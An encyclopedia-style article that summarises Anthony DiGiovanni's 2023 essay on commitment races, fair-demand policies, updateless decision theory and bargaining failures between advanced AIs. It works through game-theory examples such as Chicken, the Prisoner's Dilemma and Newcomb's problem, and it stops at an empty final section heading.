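# Anthony DiGiovanni on rationalist confusions about commitment, updatelessness and bargaining

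## The 2023 post and the games it is about

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* is an essay by Anthony DiGiovanni on how advanced AI systems would bargain with one another and make decisions. He published it on 30 August 2023 on LessWrong, the web forum of the "rationalists" in the title. DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation in London, and describes himself as an AI safety researcher focused on s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on a very large scale.

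The essay responds to claims that DiGiovanni repeatedly encountered on the forum and in private conversation. He thinks some of them do little harm individually, but together they form an outlook that undervalues technical work on preventing conflict between AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AI systems with broadly human-level abilities or better). He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he argues that the usual arguments do not support this conclusion and that people hold it too confidently.

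The seven claims, put as their holders might put them, are these:

1. Conflict leaves everyone involved worse off, so sufficiently capable AIs will avoid it.
2. The tools that let agents reach an outcome they all want will also settle disputes in which they want different outcomes.
3. An agent can prevent conflict by committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness.
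4. Agents that can make conditional commitments, or that decide "updatelessly", have no need to race each other to commit.
5. AIs must follow an acausal decision theory if they are to cooperate by reading each other's source code.
6. Everyday life is full of problems in which causal and acausal decision theories give different advice.
7. Agents with acausal decision theories do better than others, so competition will select for them.

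A commenter on the post asked why people could not leave these problems to future AIs, which should be good at the technical side of bargaining. DiGiovanni agreed that some of the work can wait. But he replied that skill at other problems does not guarantee skill at this one, and that early AIs may face it before they have thought about it much. Their human developers might also make poor decisions about commitments and build those decisions into the AIs.

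### Commitment races

Much of the essay concerns a problem that Daniel Kokotajlo described in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). A credible commitment is a binding restriction on one's future behaviour that others can verify or have good reason to believe in. In a commitment race, each party wants to lock in its demand before it learns the other's demand or is influenced by it.

Kokotajlo's argument starts from agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten someone whenever it expects the victim to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat itself, because once the threat stands, yielding has the better consequences. Kokotajlo calls these agents both "bullies" and "cowards". When two of them meet, whichever commits first has the advantage. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards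 each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other to choose between swerving and crashing.

Whether an agent commits "first" depends mostly on how little it has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, and has little to do with clock time. An agent that studies its counterpart carefully before deciding may discover a commitment it would rather not have known about, and will then adapt to it. Both agents therefore have a reason to commit early, before learning about the other's commitments. If both do so in a game of Chicken, both commit to driving straight.

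Another of Kokotajlo's examples involves two AGIs that each commit early on to punishing bullying severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are standard formulas for a fair division. Nash's maximises the product of the parties' gains, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. The formulas can give different divisions, so when the two AGIs meet years later, each considers the other a bully, and their commitments oblige them to fight.

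Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might commit before thinking through a case like that, because the race to commit first shortens the time for thinking. All the agents would gain if everyone reflected longer, but each gains by committing sooner. He does not present disaster as the default, and he labelled his claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held.

### Chicken, before and after the crash

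A numerical version of Chicken shows what goes wrong. Suppose two agents, A and B, have 100 units to divide. Daring means committing to demand 80. Swerving means accepting 50 if the other agent also swerves, or the remaining 20 if the other agent dares. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **A dares** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

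Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B swerving. Daring is worth 80*p* to A, and swerving is worth 50*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 30*p*, so daring is better whenever *p* is above 0.4. If *p* is 0.6, daring is worth 48 and swerving 38, so A dares. If B also assigns a probability of 0.6 to A swerving, B dares too, and both get nothing.

Economists judge a choice ex ante by what the agent believes when it chooses, and ex post by what happens. Ex post, the double dare is wasteful, because every other cell in the table is better for both agents. Ex ante, each agent made the choice with the higher expected payoff. DiGiovanni uses this distinction to answer the first of the seven claims. "Conflict is wasteful" describes outcomes, but agents have to choose policies before they know the outcome.

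The wastefulness of conflict still matters, because the worse a collision would be, the more confident an agent must be that the other will swerve before it makes sense to dare. If each side lost 100 units in a collision instead of ending up with nothing, A would dare only if it thought B more than 80 per cent likely to swerve. If a collision still left each side with 10, a probability above 25 per cent would be enough. DiGiovanni accepts that aggressive demands will probably be unusual, since a wider range of counterparts will accept a fair one. But he doubts that every powerful AI will find the gamble unattractive, since their values and starting beliefs may be far from human ones.

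Agents can also crash when both judge the odds correctly. Suppose each agent swerves 40 per cent of the time, and both know this. Daring and swerving then each have an expected payoff of 32, so neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour. They still collide in 36 per cent of their encounters, and each receives on average well below the 50 it would get from an even split.

### Two sources of uncertainty

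DiGiovanni traces such failures to two sources. One is private information, a standard explanation of war in political science. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why states fight when both could agree to the eventual settlement in advance and save the cost of fighting. In his example, two parties can either divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if A would win with probability *p* and the two sides' costs, as fractions of the prize, are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, risk-neutral parties both do better by settling than by fighting when A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

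That range can vanish if the parties disagree about *p*. When each is certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 satisfies both. Talking may not resolve the disagreement, because each side has private information about its own strength and resolve and gains by exaggerating both. DiGiovanni describes the same obstacle to what he calls a "mock fight" deal, in which the parties skip the fight and divide the prize according to each side's chance of winning it. One side may suspect the other of bluffing about that chance and have no way to check.

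AIs may be better placed than governments here. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests that AIs could copy themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and have them report back only what a bargain requires. In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) formalize a version of this idea, in which agents reveal private information on conditions they set in advance. They prove that this makes fully efficient agreements possible under certain assumptions.

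The other source of uncertainty is not knowing what the counterpart has committed to, which would remain even if both parties fully disclosed their strength and resolve. A mock-fight deal is only one of many settlements that both would prefer to fighting. In Fearon's example, a party could get $31, $69 or anything in between and both would still do better than war, so they can disagree over the split. If fighting is costly enough, each can truthfully say that letting it take everything would leave both better off than fighting. An agent that waits to hear the other's demand loses the chance to influence it. Each therefore has a reason to settle on a demand without knowing the other's, and the two demands may be incompatible.

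This differs from the second cause of war on Fearon's list, which is that states cannot bind themselves to honour a peaceful deal. Agents in a commitment race can bind themselves, and they get stuck by doing so. Clifton classes this case separately, as miscoordination, and argues that credibility and openness cannot eliminate it, because agents will sometimes have to commit while unsure what others have committed to. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni assumes that there is no private information and that every commitment is fully credible. Even then, one agent can lock in a demand for 50 per cent of a resource while the other locks in a demand for 70 per cent.

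### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma is easier

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The game was long the standard example of failed cooperation, and it has a neat solution when the players are computer programs.

The solution uses a program game, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing an action. The economist Preston McAfee proposed a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate. A player who switches to a different program gains nothing, because the opponent's program then defects, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. The setting is idealised, but AI systems can already take part in a version of it. In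 Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote strategies as code for opponents to read, and both cooperative and deceptive programs emerged.

McAfee's program works because the players agree on which outcome to aim for. Unless they can agree on lotteries between outcomes, mutual cooperation is the only result that both prefer to mutual defection. DiGiovanni calls this a collective action problem, in which all parties prefer the same available outcome but may fail to reach it. (He notes that once lotteries are allowed, even the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves something to bargain over, since both players prefer some lotteries to mutual defection even though those lotteries favour one of them.) In a bargaining problem, the parties prefer different Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes that can't be improved for one party without making the other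 worse off. Chicken is a bargaining problem because three of the four cells in the table above are Pareto-optimal, and A and B each rank a different one first.

A McAfee-style program for Chicken would swerve if the other program is identical and dare otherwise. Two copies would share the 100 units equally. But A could instead submit a program that always dares, and if B's program swerves against programs of that sort, A gets 80. The general theorems about such games, summarised by Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show that conditional commitments can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In this game an agent can guarantee itself 20 by swerving. Every division of the 100 units from 20–80 to 80–20 meets this condition, so the theorems rule out none of the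 outcomes in dispute.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates the failure with a game in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 gives the first assistant's principal 3 and the other principal 1, slot 2 reverses those payoffs, and slot 3 gives each of them 1. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Suppose each side thinks the other will probably submit a flexible program, one that holds out for its own favourite slot but gives way to an opponent whose code names a single slot unconditionally. The best reply to a flexible program is an unconditional one, so both sides submit unconditional programs, and these demand different slots. Each program can read the other's code, but neither contains an instruction to compromise, so the meeting never happens.

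A binding agreement made before anyone commits would help in some cases. In the Chicken example, an agent that puts the chance of the other swerving at 0.6 expects 48 from daring, so it would accept a guaranteed even split. At 0.7 it expects 56 and would refuse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld make the general point that if each player expects to dare while the other swerves, no agreement looks better to both. They add that players have a reason to claim this confidence whether or not they have it. Their paper extends the safe Pareto improvement, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes the game so that no possible result is worse for either player and some are better, so the players don't have to settle who would have won.

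### Newcomb's problem and the decision theories

The last three of the seven claims concern decision theory. Most arguments there go back to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000. An opaque one holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected causal effects, which here is taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is already in them. Acausal theories also count non-causal links between the choice and the outcome. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there.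 Logical decision theories also recommend taking one box, because the agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its own decision algorithm, on which the prediction also depends. Decisions like this, where causal and acausal theories recommend different choices, are called Newcomblike problems.

Updatelessness is a separate idea, which Wei Dai first set out in a LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its prior, its beliefs before it saw the evidence, even after learning things that would otherwise change its choice. The usual example is the "counterfactual mugging", in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value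 of $4,950. After tails, paying only loses $100, so an ordinary causal or evidential reasoner refuses, while an updateless agent still pays. In a negotiation, an updateless agent could likewise disregard a rival's aggressive demand if that was the policy it would have chosen before learning of the demand.

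## The view that fair demands prevent conflict

Many people respond to the problem of commitment races with a simple rule: ask for a fair share, and refuse the other side's demand more often the more unfair it is. DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy. He considers the belief that this policy solves bargaining the most important confusion he discusses, given how common that belief is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has done much to develop the idea.

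### Proportional rejection

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky argued that commitment races occur only between agents that "act like idiots" when they meet a counterpart that appears committed. His example is an Ultimatum Game in which one player proposes how to divide $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair and someone demands $6. He accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demander expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for $5. Committing earlier does not help the demander, because the chance of refusal depends on the size of the demand, not its timing.

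Udell (2022), in *Abadarian Trades*, applies the same rule to everyday prices. If an hour of tutoring is worth $100 to the buyer and the tutor would accept as little as $25, any price in between leaves both better off, but they have to agree on one. Udell suggests that each side commit in advance to its own notion of a fair split. Each then always accepts fair offers, and the more unfair an offer is, the less likely they are to accept it. He presents this as a way to prevent commitment races over the split.

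Tom Shlomi, commenting on Udell's post, gave the general formula for the probability of accepting a demand. If the fair bargain is worth *Y* to the counterpart and it demands *Y*′, the probability is *Y*/*Y*′, less a small margin. The table applies this formula to 100 units, with 50 as the fair share. It leaves out the margin, which would bring the demander's expected payoff just below 50.

| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Demander expects | Other party expects |
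|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 83% | 50 | 33 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 50 | 12.5 |

Asking for 80 gains the demander nothing, but deterring that demand leaves the other party worse off, with an expected 12.5 instead of the 20 it would get by always giving in. The formula also treats honest disagreement like bullying. A party that sincerely thinks it is due 60 is refused about one time in six, and both sides then get nothing.

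Udell calls this loss a tax on disagreement about fairness. It would shrink if agents settled on a shared formula, such as the Shapley value, which divides joint gains according to what each party contributes on average. Even without a shared formula, proportional rejection improves on the outcome in Kokotajlo's example, where two AGIs must fight because they use different formulas for fairness. A small difference between the formulas would produce only a small chance of a breakdown.

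### The ladder of concessions

Yudkowsky had already proposed a gentler way to handle such disagreements in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played four times between agents that know each other's source code. Each gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One agent might insist on defecting in one round while the other cooperates in all four, which would give the first agent 14 points and the second 9. Yudkowsky thinks a rational agent should refuse this deal, even though 9 is better than 8, because a counterpart that could predict acceptance would never offer anything better.

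Suppose the counterpart honestly believes that 13 for itself and 11 for Yudkowsky is fair. Accepting that split would reward anyone with a skewed notion of fairness. Yudkowsky would accept a bargain that gives him 10 and the counterpart 11. Both do better than 8, but the counterpart gets less than the 12 it would have received if it shared his idea of fairness. His rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than in the bargain he considers fair.

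He extends the rule to a series of fallback offers. An agent starts from the outcome it thinks fair, say (100, 100), with its own payoff listed first, then falls back to (98, 99), (96, 98) and so on, perhaps stopping well before the no-agreement outcome. The counterpart does the same from its own idea of fairness, and the two series should meet unless one of those ideas is badly skewed.

Neither side gains by asking for more, as an example shows. Suppose A and B divide 200 units, and A uses the ladder above. B thinks it deserves 103 and A deserves 97, and it gives up two units at each step while A loses one. B's offers are therefore 103 for itself and 97 for A, then 101 and 96, then 99 and 95, then 97 and 94. The last of these is also on A's ladder, so they settle with 97 for B and 94 for A. If B had asked for 100, it would have got 100. If it had asked for 106, the ladders would have met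 at 94 for B and 88 for A. Each unit B claims above 100 reduces B's share by one unit and A's by two.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed dropping the penalty and giving each party what the *other* thinks is its fair share. In the example, A would get 97 and B 100, which is better for both. But B's claim would then have no effect on B's own payoff, and another commenter objected that a slightly spiteful agent could claim more just to hurt the other side. Yudkowsky's version deters this because every excessive claim lowers the claimant's own payoff. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalised and generalised the idea, and DiGiovanni and colleagues later built a theorem on it.

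### Two assumptions behind the Fair Policy

An agent that never rewards unfair demands cannot be exploited by them. DiGiovanni considers this almost trivially true, since a rock cannot be exploited either, but he disputes that the Fair Policy prevents conflict. He grants that agents making symmetric demands will all agree on which symmetric solution to use. Even then, he argues, the policy solves the whole problem only if nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt it, or if the other party chooses its own policy as a best response to it.

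Agents might all adopt the Fair Policy if they could talk first, but in a commitment race they face pressure to commit before they talk. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may lock in that demand before either learns what the other has done.

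DiGiovanni thinks that, without communication, agents would converge only if they shared a decision procedure, the whole process that turns an agent's evidence into a choice. They would also have to reason, as logical decision theory allows, that their choosing the Fair Policy determines what their counterparts choose. He expects very capable agents to converge on the best methods for many kinds of problem, but he gives several reasons to doubt that they would do so here.

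Agents may have to bargain over high stakes long before they reach their full capability. Two agents could also both accept logical decision theory as their ideal but use different decision procedures. They could model the bargaining problem differently, attend to different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts where exact calculation is impossible. In *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), DiGiovanni adds that even agents alike in all these respects may have different evidence when they commit. He also doubts that competition will select for a single decision theory.

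There is also no obvious best procedure for everyone to discover, because how well a bargaining method works depends on the counterparts. Two highly capable AIs may learn correctly from experience and still disagree about whether hard demands work, because one's early counterparts mostly gave in and the other's held firm.

A commenter called Dagon had already raised this objection under Udell's post, writing that committing to a fair split "doesn't head off a commitment race, it just tries to win it." Dagon also asked why an agent with the power to shape other agents' offers should stop at a fair share. Shlomi answered that if an agent decides to hold out for 8 of 10 dollars against an opponent that reasons similarly, this mostly makes the opponent more likely to hold out for 8 too. Dagon replied that nobody had shown why the opponent should reason similarly.

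### Counterparts that do not best-respond

If the counterpart chooses its policy in response to the Fair Policy, the two agents don't need to reason similarly, because the counterpart would not benefit from asking for more. But an agent that follows the Fair Policy refuses to adapt to the counterpart's demand, for fear of exploitation. DiGiovanni asks why this agent should be confident that the counterpart won't also refuse to adapt. The counterpart may make an unconditional demand because it thinks many agents give in to such demands.

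Either side can also use proportional rejection. Suppose B thinks its fair share is 80 of the 100 units, which leaves 20 for A. If A demands 50, B can accept with a probability just under 20/50, so that A expects less than 20 and would do better to ask for 20. A commenter raised this kind of reversal with Yudkowsky, who replied that sufficiently smart agents would not reward an opponent for trying to outmanoeuvre them. The commenter agreed that superintelligences could behave this way but asked why most of them would. Refusing to reward such attempts is itself a view about what is fair, and agents with other starting beliefs might not hold it.

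The Fair Policy may fail to deter even a demander that chooses the best response to its expectations. Suppose an agent accepts a demand for 80 with a probability of 0.62, so the demander expects 49.6 from it. If some other agents would simply concede the 80, and the demander can't tell which kind it faces, demanding 80 beats asking for 50 once more than about 1.3 per cent of counterparts concede. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the penalty must be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't make skewed demands worthwhile. If agents accepted a demand for 80 only half the time, more than a quarter of counterparts would have to concede before demanding 80 beat asking for 50. But steeper penalties also mean that agents lose more when they honestly disagree about fairness.

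*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a later attempt to defend the optimistic view, ran into a related problem. It argued that artificial superintelligences could avoid learning about each other's commitments until they had made their own, and could limit the damage if the commitments overlapped. In its example, each side commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie and to destroying anything the other takes above 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, so they lose little when their demands overlap slightly.

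Its author then found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception for yielding to any counterpart that locked in an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. Yielding then avoids a fight and doesn't seem to encourage ultimatums, since the counterpart wasn't responding to the exception. But if agents do this, committing early without knowing about the exception becomes a winning strategy again.

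DiGiovanni quotes another post, in which Udell argued that an agent can win a race in this way only by accident, because it must commit before it understands why committing is valuable. DiGiovanni doesn't think the winner has to be so foolish, since a commitment that ends in a pointless fight may still have been a good gamble when it was made. He adds that an agent would probably need extreme values and little to lose to want to take such a gamble.

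A commenter called interstice suggested other reasons for agents to moderate their demands. An agent might read its counterpart's source code and see that the counterpart will refuse a high demand, or might know from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair divisions. DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities matter. But an agent committed to a high demand can hope that the other side will read *its* code and adapt. And if some agents are already committed to high demands, insisting on a fair share against everyone is also risky. He was disputing the claim that capable AIs would always avoid catastrophic conflict, which he thinks needs a stronger argument than these.

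### Opting out of the ladder

DiGiovanni thinks Yudkowsky's ladder is better than the Fair Policy alone. Once both sides have agreed to use the ladder, they avoid the worst conflict and neither gains by demanding more. He objects that one side may prefer not to agree to it.

DiGiovanni imagines an aligned AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy is very confident that Friendly will back down if there is no ladder, and it doesn't much mind a fight. It also sees that the ladder would weaken Friendly's reason to keep its demand modest, because Friendly would know that incompatible demands would lead only to a somewhat worse bargain, not a ruinous fight. Clippy therefore opts out. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy should be less confident that Friendly will back down, but he says this would need a separate argument.

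Friendly could try to fix the problem by promising to demand no more if Clippy takes part than it would if Clippy opted out. Clippy would then have less to fear from joining, but it would have to believe the promise. To check it, Clippy would have to work out what Friendly would have demanded had it believed that Clippy was staying out, after a period in which many things might have influenced Friendly's decision. That situation never occurred, so the promise may be harder to verify than an ordinary commitment about what an agent will do. The fix also depends on what Friendly infers from Clippy's choice to join or stay out.

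### Can rational agents predict each other?

Game theorists usually assume that rational players will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to what the others actually do. Two agents in equilibrium would not both hold out for 80, because each would do better by asking for less. If the assumption held for AIs, much of DiGiovanni's case would fail. In *Taboo "equilibrium"* he argues that it probably does not hold, partly because an agent may get a worse deal if it learns about its counterpart before committing. He answers three defences of the assumption.

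One defence is that rational agents will have well-calibrated beliefs, formed from each other's past behaviour and from careful thought about strategy. Its supporters can cite formal results such as Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). DiGiovanni replies that agents need to predict each other's strategies in the particular bargain they face, and past behaviour may not give them enough evidence to do so. Bob's past decisions depended on what he then believed about other agents, and he has since revised those beliefs. The earlier dealings may also have involved lower stakes or a stronger legal order. Alice can reasonably extrapolate from Bob's past behaviour in several ways.

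This reply is persuasive against the formal result, which concerns players who repeatedly play the same game and whose initial beliefs do not rule out what actually happens. Those conditions differ from a single high-stakes bargain between new kinds of agent. The reply is less persuasive against the looser claim that a moderate demand is likelier to succeed than an extreme one. Alice may be able to see this without knowing Bob's exact strategy, and DiGiovanni himself expects fair demands to be more common for this reason.

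Another defence is that rational agents can predict each other by introspection, because they will find the same considerations important. DiGiovanni thinks it is more realistic to expect several clusters of rational agents, each with its own style of reasoning, and that only members of the same cluster can predict each other accurately. He quotes the economist David Pearce, who pointed out in 1984 that the argument from introspection depends on the assumption that there is only one rational choice. This answers the claim that rationality alone guarantees coordination. But how much conflict to expect depends on how many clusters there are and how often members of different clusters meet, and DiGiovanni does not estimate either.

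The last defence is that agents' observed behaviour fits the equilibrium model. DiGiovanni replies that people routinely depart from it, even in games far simpler than a contest between conditional commitments. That is enough to reject the defence as stated, but it doesn't show that departures from equilibrium lead to conflict. The departures seen in Ultimatum Game experiments look rather like the Fair Policy. Responders often reject low offers that they should accept under the standard equilibrium analysis, and proposers commonly offer close to half.

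He is also wary of explaining bargaining by saying that an agent "doesn't want to be exploited" or wants to punish unfairness, because this doesn't explain why the agent would expect good consequences from acting that way. He grants that if humans and current AIs both find such rules of thumb intuitive, future AIs might too, but he doesn't know how strong this evidence is.

### Whether to leave the problem to AIs

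The argument for leaving these problems to future AIs is that they will have the technical skill and strong motives to solve them, and will know directly the strategic situation that people today can only guess at. DiGiovanni's main answer is that early AIs may have to commit before they have thought the problem through. He wants to be able to tell developers which decisions about an AI's commitments are probably bad, such as training an AI to follow the Fair Policy with no other safeguards.

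He also thinks that knowing how likely conflict is by default would help developers judge how cautiously to deploy even an AI that does what they intend. Such an AI might take a gamble that is rational by its own standards but reckless by theirs. At a minimum, developers could instruct it to be careful with difficult questions of decision theory when it may have to act without consulting them. He suggests, less confidently, that people may need to start early to make cooperative commitments credible. He also suggests, again tentatively, that developers with only partial control over an AI's goals and starting beliefs might still make dangerous commitments less attractive to it. These are reasons to do some of the work now, but they don't show that AIs would fail if left to do it alone, and DiGiovanni doesn't claim that they would.

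### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is narrower than the comment about idiots suggests. Wei Dai told Yudkowsky that he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that he did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer in one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that he could not resolve a basic structural issue. He wrote that he had been describing properties a solution must have, but had no way to derive a solution from first principles.

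In his reply to Yudkowsky, DiGiovanni pointed out that several outcomes can look fair in games where the players have unequal positions, and that agents in a commitment race lack common knowledge when they choose their programs. He suggested that the crux was whether all superintelligent agents would converge on the same decision procedure and expect one another to do so. He gave substantial weight to the possibility that they would not, partly because well-informed people still disagree about what it means to "win" in the standard thought experiments. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently smart agents to work out independently that they should not reward hard demands. DiGiovanni thinks that agents free of any obvious error could still start with different beliefs about their counterparts and commit to incompatible demands.

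## The view that updateless or conditional commitments end the race

Agents in a commitment race hurry because they expect that learning about each other will weaken their bargaining position. An agent that could learn and think for as long as it liked without weakening its position would have no reason to hurry. Some people expect updateless agents to have this ability. Others expect it to come from conditional commitments, whose content depends on what the other party has committed to.

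### What open-minded updatelessness solves

An updateless agent has little need to bind itself in advance, because it later does whatever its earlier self would have wanted to commit to. In the counterfactual mugging, it hands over the $100 without having promised to.

In the simple version, the agent's earlier self may have overlooked something important. An open-minded updateless agent corrects for this by asking what its past self would have committed to if it had thought of the considerations the agent has discovered since. It still declines to act on information that would reduce its bargaining power, such as news that the other side has made a hard demand, so a rival that foresees this gains nothing by moving early.

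DiGiovanni accepts part of this argument in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He grants that open-minded updatelessness might remove the worry about commitments that are foolish even ex ante because the agent overlooked something it could have considered without losing bargaining power. This might apply to Kokotajlo's example of two AGIs that fight because they use different formulas for fairness. If one of them adopted Nash's formula only because it had never considered Kalai and Smorodinsky's, it could correct the oversight when they met.

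### Back to simultaneous Chicken

DiGiovanni objects that the serious kind of commitment race does not come from oversights. When two updateless agents meet, knowing the other's demand would weaken each of them, so each chooses as if it did not know that demand. They are then back to playing Chicken with simultaneous moves, and each dares if its prior probability that the other will swerve is high enough. With the payoffs used earlier, the threshold is 0.4.

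| A's prior that B swerves | B's prior that A swerves | What happens | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | A dares, B swerves | 80, 20 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Both swerve | 50, 50 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Both dare | 0, 0 |

In the last row, each agent has followed the policy that looked best from its prior. Neither has forgotten anything, and a wiser past self with the same prior would have chosen the same policy. Further thought might change the priors, but it would not necessarily make them compatible.

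The philosopher Allan Gibbard described a similar trap in ordinary game theory in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992). He discussed a rule under which each player chooses as if it moved first and the opponent then gave its best reply. Under this rule, driving straight looks worth 80, because the opponent's best reply is to swerve, while swerving looks worth only 20. Both drivers therefore drive straight and crash. According to Gibbard, the mistake is confusing two conditionals. A player may reasonably believe "if I am going to drive straight, he expects it", since both may have worked out what is rational. It does not follow that if the player *were* to drive straight, the opponent would have expected it and swerved.

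An updateless agent doesn't have to make this mistake. It can accept that its counterpart may be ignoring it too, and dare only because it thinks the odds are good. But the table shows that two such agents can still crash.

DiGiovanni also doubts two assumptions he had granted for the sake of argument. The first is that an agent could decide updatelessly when it mattered. Acting on what one has learned works well in the vast majority of decisions, so an agent would have to overcome a strong habit in the one negotiation where it was harmful. The agent would also have to work out which act had been best before it learned what it now knows. He allows that this may be easier for AIs than for humans. The second is that counterparts would believe the agent. If they expect it to respond to new information like everyone else, they may make a hard demand and wait for it to give way.

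### Soto's argument

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, traced the difficulty to a trade-off between learning and strategic advantage. Suppose a counterfactual mugging depends on a mathematical fact instead of a coin flip, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. Before working out the digit, an agent would want to be the kind that pays. Once it knows the digit and acts on that knowledge, it no longer cares about the case where the digit is different, so it refuses to pay. But knowing more mathematics is useful in many other situations, and an agent that ignored all such facts would do worse in those.

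Negotiation poses the same problem, since an agent gives up bargaining power if it adapts to its opponent but risks conflict if it ignores them. Thinking about the opponent can itself count as learning about them, so an agent might commit after a few seconds of thought because it fears what it would learn by thinking longer.

An agent cannot escape the trade-off by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which information to use. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, the opponent can influence it; otherwise, the agent is ignoring information. Many partly updateless decision theories fall between these extremes, responding to some kinds of information and ignoring others, and Soto sees no simple rule for choosing among them. In his view, open-minded updatelessness helps identify promising partial commitments but does not remove the trade-off. A commenter defended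 open-minded updatelessness by arguing that if an agent knew a specific reason why following the policy would do harm, the policy could itself provide for stopping, and that without such a reason the agent would have no basis for expecting harm.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updatelessness had never meant refusing to learn. An updateless agent can learn anything, because it responds to each piece of information as its past self would have wanted. It should never need to stay ignorant unless some perverse counterpart would harm itself to punish the agent for knowing something. Soto agreed that the agent can learn freely and called the talk of agents "scared" of information a simplification. But the agent must still decide from its prior whether to let its *actions* depend on what it learns. Agents with different priors will decide differently, and their policies may clash.

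Yudkowsky's reply removes agents' reason to fear information, but their policies can still conflict. The remaining disagreement is about whether superintelligences will have compatible priors. Soto argued that greater intelligence may not settle this, because bargaining gets harder as the other side gets smarter. A stronger Go player can beat a given human more easily, but finds it no easier to beat a copy of itself. Smarter agents get better at coordinating, but also at obtaining a little more for themselves.

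Another commenter suggested that agents should be updateless about what they observe but should accept the results of their own reasoning. They would then never see clear thinking as dangerous. Soto replied that other agents might still ignore the results of their own reasoning to gain an advantage, and might commit early to doing so. The commenter was willing to accept some losses to such agents for a decision theory that never discourages thought.

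The most developed proposal treated the choice of a decision theory as a strategic move. Alice would design hers to reward counterparts that coordinate with her on an outcome she considers good for both. If she and Bob failed to coordinate, she would hold his expected payoff slightly below what he would have received from that outcome, and do as well for herself as she could within that limit. She could then safely study Bob, because learning that he had committed to driving straight would not oblige her to swerve.

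This extends the Fair Policy from the choice of a demand to the choice of a decision theory, and the same objection applies. Soto shared the intuition behind it but pointed out that Bob could adopt a decision theory that punishes ideas of fairness too far from his own. Whether Alice's design works therefore depends on what Bob believes when he makes his choice. Soto added that an agent could never be harmed by information only if its decision theory were completely updateless, which would tie it permanently to a prior formed in ignorance.

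Neither side ruled out success in practice. Soto thought that much of the relevant thinking may be safe, given what people already know about how agents reason, and that some procedures may work for all practical purposes. The post disputes only that easy coordination among most superintelligences is "very likely", meaning more than 80 per cent probable. It also suggests that developers who saw a young AGI about to make a naive commitment could teach it ideas that are safe to learn, such as safe Pareto improvements.

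### Why looking first invites a higher demand

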